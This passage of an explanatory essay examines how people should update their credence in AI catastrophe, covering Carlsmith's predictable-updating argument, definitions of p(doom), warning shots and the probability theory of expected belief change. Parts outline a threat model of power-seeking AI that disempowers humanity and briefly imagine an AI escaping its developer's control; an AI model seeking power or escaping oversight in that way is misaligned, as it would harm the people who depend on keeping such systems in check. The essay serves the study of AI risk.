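# Updating beliefs about AI risk before warning shots arrive

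## The problem of foreseeable worry

A predictable update is a change of belief that a person could have seen coming. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the phrase usually describes what happens when a company releases a stronger model. People try it and are impressed, and many who had never worried that AI might end in catastrophe become much more worried. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described this pattern, which he had noticed in himself, in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), two months after OpenAI released GPT-4.

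Becoming more worried about AI after a new development is often reasonable. Someone who did not expect AI to improve so fast learns something when it does, and so does someone who sees experts sign public warnings or resign. It is odder when the person expected the development. Suppose that in 2023 a woman thinks it very likely that an AI system will soon reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. She also thinks a catastrophe from AI is very unlikely. Two years later a system reaches that standard, and within a week she is badly frightened. Since she expected this result, it is unclear why she was not already more worried in 2023.

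Someone who predicts an event and then becomes more worried about AI when it happens may have learned more from it than she had predicted, such as how the system reached its answers. Her earlier estimate of the risk may instead have been too low all along, because she had never worked out what her own expectations implied. Or the earlier estimate may have been sound, and she is overreacting to seeing the event up close. An onlooker cannot easily tell these cases apart, since in each one a low estimate is followed by an expected event and then a higher estimate. Knowing that she could have foreseen the change does not settle which case applies, because probability theory allows a person to foresee the likely direction of a change in belief, as long as the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, average out to zero.

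### Credence, AI risk and p(doom)

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, from 0 to 100%. Someone who gives a 10% chance of rain on each of many days should expect rain on about one in ten of them. An update is a change of credence in response to evidence or further thought. Further thought counts because, even without new evidence, a person can discover that two of her beliefs conflict.

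AI risk, in the sense used here, is the risk of an existential catastrophe caused by AI systems whose goals conflict with what people want. Fraud, job losses and terrorists' use of AI all fall outside it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke this risk into a chain of six claims about the world by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion, and that make plans with a fairly accurate grasp of what gaining power over humans would achieve.
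2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with damage above $1 trillion.
5. Some of this grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

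He gave each claim a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them to get about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%.

Few of the figures in circulation come with that much detail. They usually go by the informal name p(doom), short for "probability of doom", which covers several different quantities. Some speakers count only human extinction, while others include dystopias. Some count only outcomes before a date such as 2040, and some include disasters that people cause by misusing AI. *What is "p(doom)"?* credits these distinctions to the writer Isaac King, who adds that stating a high figure also signals membership in a social group. The deadline causes the most trouble in practice. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, a collection of public figures' estimates kept by a group that campaigns to halt AI development, warns that speakers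 often leave it out.

More careful vocabulary helps only somewhat. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys four broad approaches to defining that term, one of which is extinction. The differences are large enough to change whether a given future counts as a catastrophe. Suppose humanity keeps the Solar System but loses the billions of galaxies it might have reached. That is an existential catastrophe on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, but a contributor to the discussion of *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* argues that it is plausibly not "doom". *Quick polls on AGI doom* raises a similar case, in which AI takes power away from humans while human welfare rises quickly. Many people who care mainly about the far future would call that a catastrophe, and others would not.

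It can be hard to tell from published estimates whether a person has updated. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) put a "double-digit" probability on AI destroying the entire future of the human species. His worry could have risen sharply, stayed the same or even fallen since his 2022 estimate, because "double-digit" covers anything from 10% to 99%, and the earlier estimate ended at 2070 while the later one has no end date.

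### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford, according to the biography in Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*. In 2019 he joined the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, on a team that investigated the beliefs behind its spending on AI. He now works at the AI company Anthropic on the document that sets out the intended character of its model, Claude. He wrote the 2023 essay partly because he was dissatisfied with his own 5% estimate of the chance of catastrophe. He had also estimated a 65% chance that the kind of advanced systems his argument was about would arrive by 2070. Since the catastrophe requires those systems, 5% overall means about 8% if they arrive (5 divided by 65). His report therefore implied that, if he were faced with machines that outdid humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe.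 When he imagined that situation, he expected to be much more frightened than that. Carlsmith allows that he may have seen some worrying evidence between the two estimates, but he is inclined to think the first number was simply wrong.

He traces the problem to the difference between what people conclude on reflection and what they expect at gut level. On reflection he had thought that language models would improve fast, but part of him was still surprised when he used the new ones. In April 2023 he came across a paper in which 25 AI agents lived in a simulated town, like the one in the computer game *The Sims*, and organised a Valentine's Day party. As he read it, he felt more inclined to believe that we live in a computer simulation. Yet months earlier a friend had remarked that intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations, and he had not doubted it. The paper contained almost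 nothing that he had not already expected on reflection. If the prospect of such simulations was a reason to take the hypothesis more seriously, it had been one since that conversation or earlier.

From cases like this, Carlsmith draws the rule that people should ask how worried they will be when they can see advanced AI up close, and be that worried now. The rule assumes that the later reaction deserves trust. Carlsmith does not claim that it always does, and each person has to judge this for themselves. The rule can also call for less worry. Someone nearly certain of doom who expects future models to reassure her should be less certain today. A sceptic who has thought about it honestly and expects to look at much stronger systems without alarm has nothing to correct under this rule, though she may be mistaken about AI. The rule also does not require anyone to keep an old estimate for the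 sake of consistency, so a person who said 0.1% last year and now believes 10% should say 10%.

Much of what the essay placed in the future has since happened. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) recorded gold-medal performance on Olympiad questions, a milestone Carlsmith had imagined. As of late 2026, AI systems have gone far beyond it, in mathematics and in long tasks they carry out with little supervision.

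### The two roles of a warning shot

Some people who assign a low probability to AI risk say they will reconsider after a warning shot. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a page of historical cases from a group that researches the future of AI, notes that writers use this and related terms inconsistently, and quotes one definition that requires a warning shot to be a global catastrophe itself. A wider definition is more useful for questions about belief, because an event can be informative without hurting anyone. Under that definition, a warning shot is an AI incident short of catastrophe that people take, or could take, as evidence of greater danger to come. The July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, is a recent candidate.

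A warning shot can be evidence about how dangerous AI is, and it can also make it possible for people who already had reasons to act to do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, illustrated the second effect in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued that smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than a ringing alarm, since most alarms are false, but that people leave the building for the alarm because it makes leaving socially acceptable. He expected no such alarm for AI. Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, doubted that people depend on alarms this much, even in fires. She argued that concern usually grows through accumulating evidence, discussion and a few people who risk embarrassment by speaking early, and that each person can choose when in that escalation to act.

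An event can change policy without providing much evidence about risk. Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, may be an example. AI Impacts lists the announcement of Dolly by scientists in Scotland in 1997 as a warning sign for genetically modified organisms, though it rates the event's relevance to them as low and the harm it caused as nil. It also links the event to a double-digit rise in opposition to those organisms in many European countries between 1996 and 1999. The attribution is loose, since the same page connects the rise to mad cow disease. But if it is even partly right, an event that provided little evidence about the safety of modified crops helped to change policy on them. A laboratory result could also convince every specialist who reads it without leading any government to act.

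The distinction also separates two kinds of condition that people set for a warning shot. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 post that favours an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI, lists what such an event needs to bring about effective action. It should make a strong impression, happen suddenly, turn people against further AI development and arrive while a policy response is ready. People must also blame AI for it, even if AI was not actually responsible. An event could meet all these conditions for political effect and still give a careful observer very little new information. A further condition, that the event be unexpected, concerns evidence, because people have no reason to change their minds when they observe something they had fully predicted.

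People are rarely certain that an event will happen, and someone who was 80% sure of it still learns a little when it does. But the problem of foreseeable worry returns, because the more confidently someone expects incidents of a certain kind, the less the next one should change her estimate of the risk, however strongly the public reacts. She may still learn something from the reaction itself. Whether governments respond to an incident, and how well, affects the chance of a later catastrophe, so an incident can also change a forecast through the response it prompts.

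One complaint in the discussion of *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* is that the term "warning shot" is circular in practice, because a person who promises to worry after one has promised to be convinced by whatever convinces them. The complaint holds only if the person never says which events would qualify.

### Why the timing matters

A belief that changes only after a visible event may change too late to be useful. Bengio and colleagues describe the policymakers' side of this problem as an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely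 to backfire, but it rules out waiting for conclusive evidence when the harms are severe. It proposes working on some risks now and deferring others until there is more evidence about the capabilities involved. This deferral depends on a forecast that people will still foresee the deferred risks before they materialise, provided safety research speeds up alongside AI.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a comparable position on regulation. In a passage quoted in *Preparing for a Warning Shot*, he sees a decent chance that much stronger action will eventually be warranted, but says this depends on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* objects to this kind of waiting because the right sort of event may never come, or may come too late for prevention.

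Delaying a belief is harder to defend than delaying an action. A government that already thinks the danger considerable can reasonably hold back a costly measure until it knows which version would work, though whether that is the right decision depends on how much harm the delay does. But someone who thinks strong evidence of danger will probably turn up within five years, and who would be very worried if it did, already has a reason for some of that worry. If she leaves it out of her present estimate, every decision she bases on that estimate in the meantime, including the decision to wait, will assume less danger than her own expectations support.

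Imagined evidence can mislead people who revise their beliefs early. A person who pictures an AI system escaping its developer's control tends to imagine that it escapes because it wants power. A real escape might have another cause, such as a badly written instruction, and would then support a different conclusion. She may also picture only the frightening futures and leave out those in which five years pass without such an event. Those futures ought to reassure her somewhat, so an early estimate has to account for them too.

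## What probability theory says about future beliefs

The possible changes in a credence, weighted by their probabilities, must average to zero. This rule has a short proof. It also implies a limit on how likely a large rise can be, and a figure for how much the credence should move in total before the question is answered.

### Conservation of expected evidence

Take a claim H, say that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and an observation D that may or may not come, say a company's report that one of its models deceived its testers. P(H) is a person's present credence in H. P(H|D), "the probability of H given D", is the credence she will hold after observing D if she follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in response to evidence. She will either observe D or not, so the law of total probability splits her present credence into two parts:

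P(H) = P(H and D) + P(H and not-D)

Each part is the chance of that outcome multiplied by the credence she would hold after it:

P(H) = P(D) × P(H|D) + P(not-D) × P(H|not-D)

The right-hand side is the average of the two credences she might hold later, weighted by how likely she now thinks each one is. It must equal the left-hand side, which is her credence today. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) gave this rule the name now common in discussions of AI risk, but the result is much older. It is also called the "law of total expectation" and the "law of iterated expectations", according to Alignment Forum's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*.

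Yudkowsky illustrates the rule with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee criticised in 1631. The accusers took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but they also took a virtuous life as proof, reasoning that witches pretend to be good. These inferences cannot both be right. If a virtuous life makes guilt more likely, a wicked life must make it less likely, or the average of the two later credences would be higher than the present one. Carlsmith overheard a milder version of this mistake in 2018, when someone worried about AI said that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. If an observation would raise someone's credence, its absence must lower it, though perhaps by very little.

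"Not-D" covers every outcome other than D, including the company publishing nothing. Publishing nothing may be much weaker evidence than a report that the company's models passed every test. The equation balances the alarming report against all the alternatives together.

The rule also applies to the next piece of evidence, and to the one after that. Write p₀ for a person's credence today and pₜ for her credence after t pieces of evidence, and let E( ) stand for an expected value, meaning an average weighted by probability. Then, at every stage:

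E(pₜ₊₁ | p₀, p₁, …, pₜ) = pₜ

However her credence has changed so far, its expected next value is its current value. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game, where each bet may win or lose but the average gain is zero.

All the probabilities here are the person's own. An onlooker who knows more than she does may have good reason to expect her credence to rise on average, just as someone who has seen the cards can expect a particular player to lose. The result also assumes that the claim stays the same. If "doom" meant extinction last year and includes any loss of human control this year, the two probabilities are for different claims and the result does not apply.

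### Foreseeing the direction of a change

The rule requires the average of a person's possible later credences to equal her current credence, but she can still be nearly sure that her credence will rise. People often shorten the rule to "you cannot predict how your beliefs will change", and the title of a 2022 post, *Your Future Self's Credences Should Be Unpredictable to You*, is close to that wording. The Alignment Forum entry derives the equation correctly but closes by advising anyone who can anticipate updating in a particular direction to "just go ahead and update now", which is wrong if taken literally.

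Carlsmith's example is an election. Someone is 99% sure that Donald Trump has won and is about to open a newspaper that will report the result. She should be 99% sure that her credence is about to rise, to 100%. If she followed the advice and moved to 100% now, she would be ignoring the 1% chance that the newspaper reports a defeat and her credence falls to zero. The likely change is a gain of one point and the unlikely one is a loss of 99. Weighted by their probabilities, they cancel:

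0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0

Yudkowsky's essay already describes this balance, in which a high chance of weak evidence in one direction offsets a low chance of strong evidence in the other. But Carlsmith says some of Yudkowsky's later public comments suggest the simpler, mistaken version.

His second example is closer to the way people think about AI. It concerns GPT-6, which in 2023 was only an imagined future model. Suppose a woman is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", whatever that means to her. If it is, she will put the probability of doom at 50%, and if it is not, at 10%. Her present credence should then be:

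0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

| What GPT-6 turns out to be | Probability | Her later credence in doom | Change from 42% | Probability × change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scary smart | 80% | 50% | +8 points | +6.4 |
| Not scary smart | 20% | 10% | −32 points | −6.4 |

She can know in advance that she will probably become more worried when the model appears, and this doesn't mean she has made a mistake. If she adopted 50% today to correct for it, she would be ignoring the one-in-five chance that the model disappoints.

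The mistake Carlsmith has in mind happens earlier, when she fills in the numbers. Today, before she has seen such a model, she might say 10% without dividing the future into cases. Or she might divide it but imagine the frightening case only vaguely, and give doom 20% if the model is scary smart and 10% if it is not. That correctly works out to 18% overall, and the figure obeys the rule. But when the model arrives, her estimate is 50%, not the 20% she had assigned to that case.

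In principle, someone could make money from that gap. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if doom occurs, ignoring the problem of collecting. A trader asks her today to agree to sell the ticket for $30 if GPT-6 is scary smart. She accepts, because she expects the ticket to be worth $20 to her in that case. When GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, she values the ticket at $50 but must sell it for $30. If she then buys it back at her new price, she has lost $20 whether or not doom occurs. The loss shows that her earlier and later numbers conflict, but not which of them was wrong, since a person who panicked over a harmless model would lose the same $20.

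A rise in credence can therefore be very likely, but it cannot be certain. If a person were sure that her credence would be higher tomorrow, the average of tomorrow's possible credences would exceed today's, which would break the rule. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2023) gives a proof along these lines for someone whose evidence arrives in separate steps. In some situations, a credence should rise slowly for years before it falls.

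### The limit on increases

The fixed average also restricts how likely a large rise can be. Let p be a person's present credence, and let a be the probability that on some later date it will be at least x times as large. Those futures alone contribute at least a × xp to the average of her later credences. The remaining futures cannot contribute less than zero, because no credence is negative. The whole average has to equal p, so a × xp can be no more than p, and therefore:

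a ≤ 1/x

Markov's inequality, which holds for any quantity that is never negative, implies that there is at most a 50% chance that a credence will have doubled by a given date, and at most a 10% chance that it will be ten times as large. The chance reaches these limits only if the credence falls to zero whenever it doesn't rise that much, so in most realistic cases the chance is lower.

Carlsmith makes the stronger claim that the limit holds for the credence *ever* reaching the higher level. Someone might be at 1% now, at 10% in 2030 and back at 1% in 2035, and Markov's inequality applied to 2035 would not count the rise in 2030. The stronger claim is also true and is called Ville's inequality. To see why it holds, suppose this person writes down their credence the first time it reaches x times today's level, or their final credence if that never happens. The optional stopping theorem guarantees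 that the number written down still averages p, because choosing when to stop cannot make a fair game profitable on average. Markov's inequality then applies to that number.

Pruss describes a case, due to the philosopher Alan Hájek, that shows how the limit works. A cable engineer will come at some moment after 8 a.m. and no later than 4 p.m. A customer who considers all moments equally likely gives 50% to an afternoon visit. As soon as any time passes without a visit, as some must, her credence rises above 50%. So when evidence arrives continuously, a person can be certain of a rise in her credence, but only of an indefinitely small one. For the customer's credence to reach 51%, the engineer must stay away for about the first nine minutes. The chance of that is 50/51, or about 98%, which is the maximum Ville's inequality allows.

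If someone puts the probability of AI doom at 1%, the limit gives her at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 2%, a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%, and a 2% chance of ever reaching 50%. If she thinks the next decade's models are quite likely to bring her to 10%, her current estimate is too low by her own standards. Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to people who are waiting for the argument to become academically respectable. Suppose a sceptic puts doom below 0.1%, but would move above 1% if a journal such as *Nature* published the argument, and thinks there is a 10% chance of such a paper. That possibility alone adds more than 0.1% to her expected future estimate, so she cannot consistently stay below 0.1% today.

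The limit is much tighter for extremely low estimates. Carlsmith's example is the philosopher David Thorstad, who reviewed the 2021 report and estimated the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Like Carlsmith, Thorstad multiplied the probabilities of several steps. He gave 0.1% to the claim that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and 0.5% to the claim that the resulting failures would grow until they disempowered humanity. Someone with his overall estimate must think the chance of ever reaching 0.2%, which most people would still call low, is at most one in 10,000, and the chance of ever reaching 1% is at most one in 50,000.

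Carlsmith then imagines a person with this figure who meets an impressive GPT-6 and begins to feel that doom is perhaps 1% likely. If the model's quality alone caused the change, she should have thought beforehand that the chance of a model that good was at most 1 in 50,000. If she had instead thought such a model more likely than not, her estimate after seeing it should still be below 0.00004%, because an event she gave more than a 50% chance cannot double her estimate. Either she learned something else from the model or one of her numbers was wrong.

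None of this shows that one in five million is the wrong estimate. A person can consistently hold it if she is almost certain that her estimate will never rise much. Thorstad's later views fit that description reasonably well. He came to regard the figure as too high, and he doubts that anyone can estimate AI risk in a methodologically sound way. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) still rejects the main argument for the danger, which depends on a strong form of the instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that agents with very different goals would all seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He finds that none of the leading defences establishes a strong enough form of the thesis. The limit is a bigger problem for people who adopt a figure like his without his confidence that it won't change much.

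The same limit applies to someone who is 99.99% sure of doom and so gives survival a 0.01% chance. She can give at most a 1% chance to her credence in doom ever falling to 99%, because her credence in survival would have to rise a hundredfold. She can give at most a 0.1% chance to it ever falling to 90%. If she also thinks a technical breakthrough might well change her mind, she has the same problem as the sceptic who is waiting for a paper in *Nature*.

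Probability theory restricts falls from a low estimate much less than rises. A person at 10% could have a 60% chance of halving her estimate to 5% if she also had a 40% chance of rising to 17.5%. Her chance of halving it could even be almost 95%, if the remaining futures took her close to 100%. The limit on a fall comes from applying the same argument to the opposite claim, which starts at 90% and has little room to grow. A sceptic can therefore be more confident that she will become more sceptical than that she will become several times as worried.

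Together, the limits on rises and falls rule out much ordinary wavering. Carlsmith reports that on some days he cannot see how AI could go well, and on others he finds the argument for catastrophe oddly specific. Suppose a person expects her credence in catastrophe to swing between 20% and 30% in this way. From 20%, the chance of reaching 30% is at most two-thirds. From 30%, the chance of returning to 20% is at most seven-eighths, because her credence in survival would have to rise from 70% to 80%. The chance of ten round trips is then below half a percent. Someone who foresees many such swings is probably foreseeing changes in her mood or in which arguments are on her mind.

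When Carlsmith published his 5% estimate, he should have given less than a 50% chance to its more than doubling, as it soon did. But he is wary of using the limit to win arguments about very small probabilities. In a dialogue he invents, someone is pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato. She answers one in 10⁵⁰ and a moment later revises it to one in 10⁴⁰. That is a ten-billion-fold increase, which she should have considered practically impossible. But she never had worked-out expectations about potatoes, and her first number was a way of saying "no". People may have arrived at some very low figures for AI risk in the same way, and in those cases applying the limit mainly shows that the speaker has not yet made an estimate.

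### How much a credence should move in total

The martingale property also determines how much a credence should be expected to move before the person learns the answer. The measure has to be the sum of the *squared* changes. In a single step from pₜ to pₜ₊₁, the squared change is:

(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)² = pₜ₊₁² − 2pₜpₜ₊₁ + pₜ²

Since pₜ₊₁ averages pₜ, the middle term averages −2pₜ², and the expected squared change comes to E(pₜ₊₁²) − pₜ². Adding up all the steps cancels everything between the first credence and the last, which leaves the average of the final credence squared, minus p₀². Once the person knows the answer, her credence is either 0 or 1, and squaring changes neither number. So the average of the final credence squared is just the average final credence, p₀. With p for the starting credence:

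expected sum of squared changes = p − p² = p(1 − p)

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, build a theory on this identity and use it to test whether real forecasters change their minds too much. They note that the identity appeared earlier, in a 1977 footnote by Mertens and Zamir. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. In these terms, a person should expect her beliefs to move, in total, by as much as she expects her uncertainty to fall.

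Suppose a coin will be tossed twice. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%, so the expected total of the squared changes in credence should be 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. Half the time the first toss lands tails and the credence drops from 25% to zero, a squared change of 1/16. The other half of the time it rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, for a total of 5/16. The average of 1/16 and 5/16 is 3/16. If the sizes of the changes are added without squaring, the expected total has no such fixed value, because many tiny changes back and forth can add up to any total.

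Thomas Kwa (2024), in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, applied this arithmetic to how often people should update. A change of one percentage point, squared, is 0.0001. For someone who starts at 50%, the squared changes have an expected total of 0.25, so if she always moves by one point, she should expect 2,500 moves before she reaches 0 or 100%. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that is four or five moves a week. Someone who starts at 10% should expect 900 moves, or nearly two a week. The expected number of moves is inversely proportional to the square of their size, so larger moves should be less frequent.

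| Present credence | Expected total, p(1 − p) | One-point moves | Five-point moves | Ten-point moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 2,500 | 100 | 25 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 1,600 | 64 | 16 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 900 | 36 | 9 |

Kwa did not expect anyone to make five such changes a week in practice. He accepted that large events would account for some of the movement, and guessed that an ideal market price for AI doom would move by a point in perhaps half of all weeks. The rate also depends on the ten-year period. If the question is not resolved until 2070, the deadline in Carlsmith's report, 900 moves starting in late 2026 would average about one every two and a half weeks.

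These figures are averages, and for low credences the average is a poor guide to what will probably happen. A person who starts at 1% makes 99 one-point moves on average, but half the time her first move takes her to zero and ends the process. From 10%, the average is 900 moves, while the median is about 220. A few very long sequences, in which the person becomes seriously worried before she learns the answer, raise the average.

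A participant in the discussion named Lawrence raised a more basic objection, that evidence need not come in small, equal steps. Suppose someone gives doom 50%, thinks it equally likely to strike at any time in the next ten years, and expects no warning. Each quiet week lowers her credence by about a tenth of a point. Her credence can change sharply only if the catastrophe happens, so the expected number of weeks with a change of more than one point is a half. The identity still holds, since her expected total is 0.25 as before, but almost all of it comes from a single possible jump. Others in the thread *But… Why would p(doom) move like Brownian motion* made a related point. Brownian motion, which models a quantity moved by countless tiny independent shocks, is only one kind of martingale, and the rule does not require it. One of them defended a weaker form of Kwa's reasoning, that if small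 updates make up a substantial share of the expected total, there must be many of them.

The dispute is about how news of AI risk arrives. Kwa thinks it arrives in many pieces. A company publishes test results for a new model, the public tries the model some weeks later, and over the following months researchers find out whether they can supervise it and understand how it works. He compares this with the American stock market, where a 1% move in a week is routine, although a few weeks of much larger moves each decade make up part of the total movement. Lawrence reported that superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, make many small updates, and that rounding their forecasts to coarser steps reduces accuracy. That evidence comes from questions that resolve soon, and it may not apply to a catastrophe that could be decades away.

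The two eventually agreed on a joint statement that weekly one-point changes are consistent with rationality under plausible assumptions, including some in which occasional ten-point shocks make up as much as half of the expected total. They also agreed that Lawrence's no-warning model is almost never right for a sufficiently capable reasoner. He remained unsure whether most people should change their estimates that often. Neither recommended trying to, because fixating on individual news stories is a bad way to forecast.

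The identity helps to judge the size of a sudden change of mind. A person who goes from 10% to 40% after one incident makes a squared change of 0.09, the same as 900 moves of one percentage point. At 10%, that is also the total squared change she should have expected from all her updates until the question was settled. Such a jump can be a correct response to the incident, but beforehand she should have given it no more than a one in four chance of happening.

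## When a steady trend in belief is rational

Some people's worry about AI rises by a point or two every few months, for years, until onlookers complain that anyone could have predicted where it would end. Such a rise can be predictable in three senses. The person may have thought at each stage that her credence was more likely to rise than fall. The average of her possible later credences, weighted by her own probabilities, may have been higher than her credence at the time. Or someone who knows how the world turned out may look back and find that most of her changes went the same way. Only the second violates probability theory, so her credence can rise steadily without any mistake on her part.

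An example from the philosopher Kevin Dorst, retold in *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, does break the rule about averages. A man gives 50% to the claim that abortion is wrong and 50% to the claim that guns increase safety. He sees no connection between them, so he gives 50% to the claims matching, meaning that both are true or both are false. But he knows that he is about to become politically opinionated, and that nearly everyone who becomes opinionated accepts both claims or rejects both. Whichever side he joins, he will be more confident that the claims match, so his average later credence that they match is above 50%. On the standard assumptions, he should either raise his credence now or regard the coming change as something other than learning. Dorst thinks a foreseeable drift like this can be rational, but his view requires giving up some of the standard Bayesian assumptions.

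### Whether evidence leads toward the truth

Carlsmith suggests that in many situations, but not all, people should expect new evidence to move them toward the truth. In those situations, someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely should expect to become less worried over time, and should be suspicious if her worry keeps growing. One version of this idea has been proved mathematically.

Before GPT-6 appeared, the woman put the probability of doom at 42%, with an 80% chance that she would move to 50% and a 20% chance that she would fall to 10%. Suppose doom really is coming, and an outsider knows only that. By her estimates, scary-smart models are more common in futures that end in doom, so the outsider gives her about a 95% chance of moving up to 50% and expects her later credence to average about 48%. An outsider who knows that doom is not coming expects an average of about 38%. The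 woman doesn't know which outsider is right, so she weights the two averages by 0.42 and 0.58 and expects her later credence to average 42%, the same as it is now.

The general proof is short. Write p for her present credence in a claim and q for her later one. Among the futures in which she ends up at a particular q, the claim is true in a fraction q of them, by her own reckoning. Learning that the claim is true therefore makes each value of q more likely in proportion to its size, and the average of q becomes E(q²)/p. Since the average of q² exceeds p² by the expected squared change in her credence:

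E(q | the claim is true) = p + E[(q − p)²] / p

The added term is never negative, and it is zero only if the evidence cannot change her belief. In the GPT-6 case, the expected squared change is 0.0256, and dividing it by 0.42 gives the six extra percentage points.

Francetich and Kreps (2014) give their own proof in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*. They asked a substantial number of economists and statisticians whether they knew the result. None did, though none found it surprising. A version of it appears in a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good, who credited Alan Turing. Sergiu Hart and Yosef Rinott prove a stronger result in *Posterior Probabilities* (2022). For any level of credence, the outsider who knows the claim is true assigns at least as high a probability as she does to her credence ending up above that level.

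All of this concerns averages and overall chances, and the most likely single update can still lead away from the truth, as Francetich and Kreps show with a die. Alice is 90% confident that the die is fair and 10% confident that it is loaded so that a five comes up 20% of the time, with the other faces equally likely. If it is loaded, there is an 80% chance that her first throw isn't a five, which lowers her credence that the die is loaded from 10% to about 9.6%. There is a 20% chance that she throws a five, which raises it to about 11.8%. Her credence therefore rises slightly on average, to 10.06%, even though it will most likely fall.

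The GPT-6 example works the same way if doom is not coming. GPT-6 will be scary smart in about 69% of those futures, and she will move up to 50%, away from the truth. Her average estimate falls only because she drops to 10% in the other 31%.

Honest updating limits her chance of being badly misled. By her own reckoning, doom follows in at most one in a thousand of the futures in which her credence falls to 0.1% or lower at some point. So the chance that doom is coming *and* her credence falls that low is at most 0.1%. If her credence is 10% today, the chance that it falls that low given that doom is coming is at most 0.1% divided by 10%, or 1%. Francetich and Kreps use logarithms to derive a looser limit, which would be one in three for these figures.

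Carlsmith's rule of thumb is safest when the evidence is equally accurate in both directions. A sceptic who puts the risk at 5% might be waiting for a test of AI systems that gives the right answer two times in three, whatever the right answer is. She should expect an alarming result 35% of the time and a reassuring one 65% of the time, so she will probably become more sceptical. With a test like this, people are always more likely to move toward what they already think more probable. But much of the evidence about AI is lopsided, because it confirms one condition for a catastrophe without bearing on the others.

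### The waterfall and the car trip

Grace gave Carlsmith two examples of lopsided evidence. In one, a woman is in a boat on a river. She is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead, and if there isn't, she will pass a sign after one mile telling her so. If there is a waterfall, she thinks there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill her. Her credence that she will die is therefore 80% × 10%, or 8%. There is an 80% chance that she will see no sign at one mile, and her credence will then rise to 10%. If she does see the sign, it will fall to zero. It is therefore rational for her to think that she will probably become more worried about dying, even though she thinks she will probably survive.

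An outsider's expectation of her credence depends on what the outsider knows. Someone who knows only that she will survive expects her credence at the one-mile point to average about 7.8%, slightly below where it started, as the theorem requires. Someone who knows that there is a *small* waterfall ahead is certain that it will rise to 10%. So the guarantee that her credence will move toward the truth on average applies to an outsider who knows only whether the claim is true, and it can fail for one who knows more. Another paper by Hart and Rinott, also titled *Posterior Probabilities*, studies the more general case in which a person tracks her belief in one claim while a different one generates the evidence.

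The other example is a long drive planned for 3 p.m., with a 10% chance that the trip falls through. If the risk of an accident on the drive is one in 10,000, the risk for the day starts at nine in 100,000. It rises gradually to one in 10,000 as three o'clock approaches and nobody cancels, then falls during the drive as fewer miles remain. A sensible traveller could have predicted that morning that her worry would rise and then fall in this way.

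Carlsmith thinks some views about AI follow this pattern. A person may think it more likely than not that someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can, but see only a small chance that it will end in catastrophe. She should become more worried as evidence for AGI comes in, then less worried if AGI turns out not to be catastrophic. But this depends on her being unable to tell whether AGI would be catastrophic until it is nearly here.

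A little hearing is enough to reverse the forecast. Imagine that at the one-mile point the woman in the boat can also listen, and that her ear judges the size of a waterfall correctly 80% of the time. The possibilities are now these:

| At the one-mile point | Probability | Her credence that she will die |
|---|---|---|
| She sees the "no waterfall" sign | 20% | 0% |
| No sign, and the water sounds gentle | 59% | 2.7% |
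| No sign, and the water sounds loud | 21% | 31% |

The average is still 8%, but there is now a 79% chance that her worry falls. For AI, it matters whether tests, experiments and work on understanding these systems will reliably indicate the danger before it arrives. A sceptic who thinks they will should expect that she will probably be reassured. If she expects to become more worried instead, she needs to believe that people will learn whether AGI is coming well before they learn whether it is safe. Some people who are very worried about AI believe roughly this, because they think everything could look fine until shortly before a catastrophe.

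### How far confirmation can raise the estimate

The boat also shows how *much* more worried a person can expect to become. Her credence went from 8% to 10%, a factor of 1.25, which is 1 divided by the 80% chance of a waterfall. For AI, if a catastrophe is possible only once someone builds AGI:

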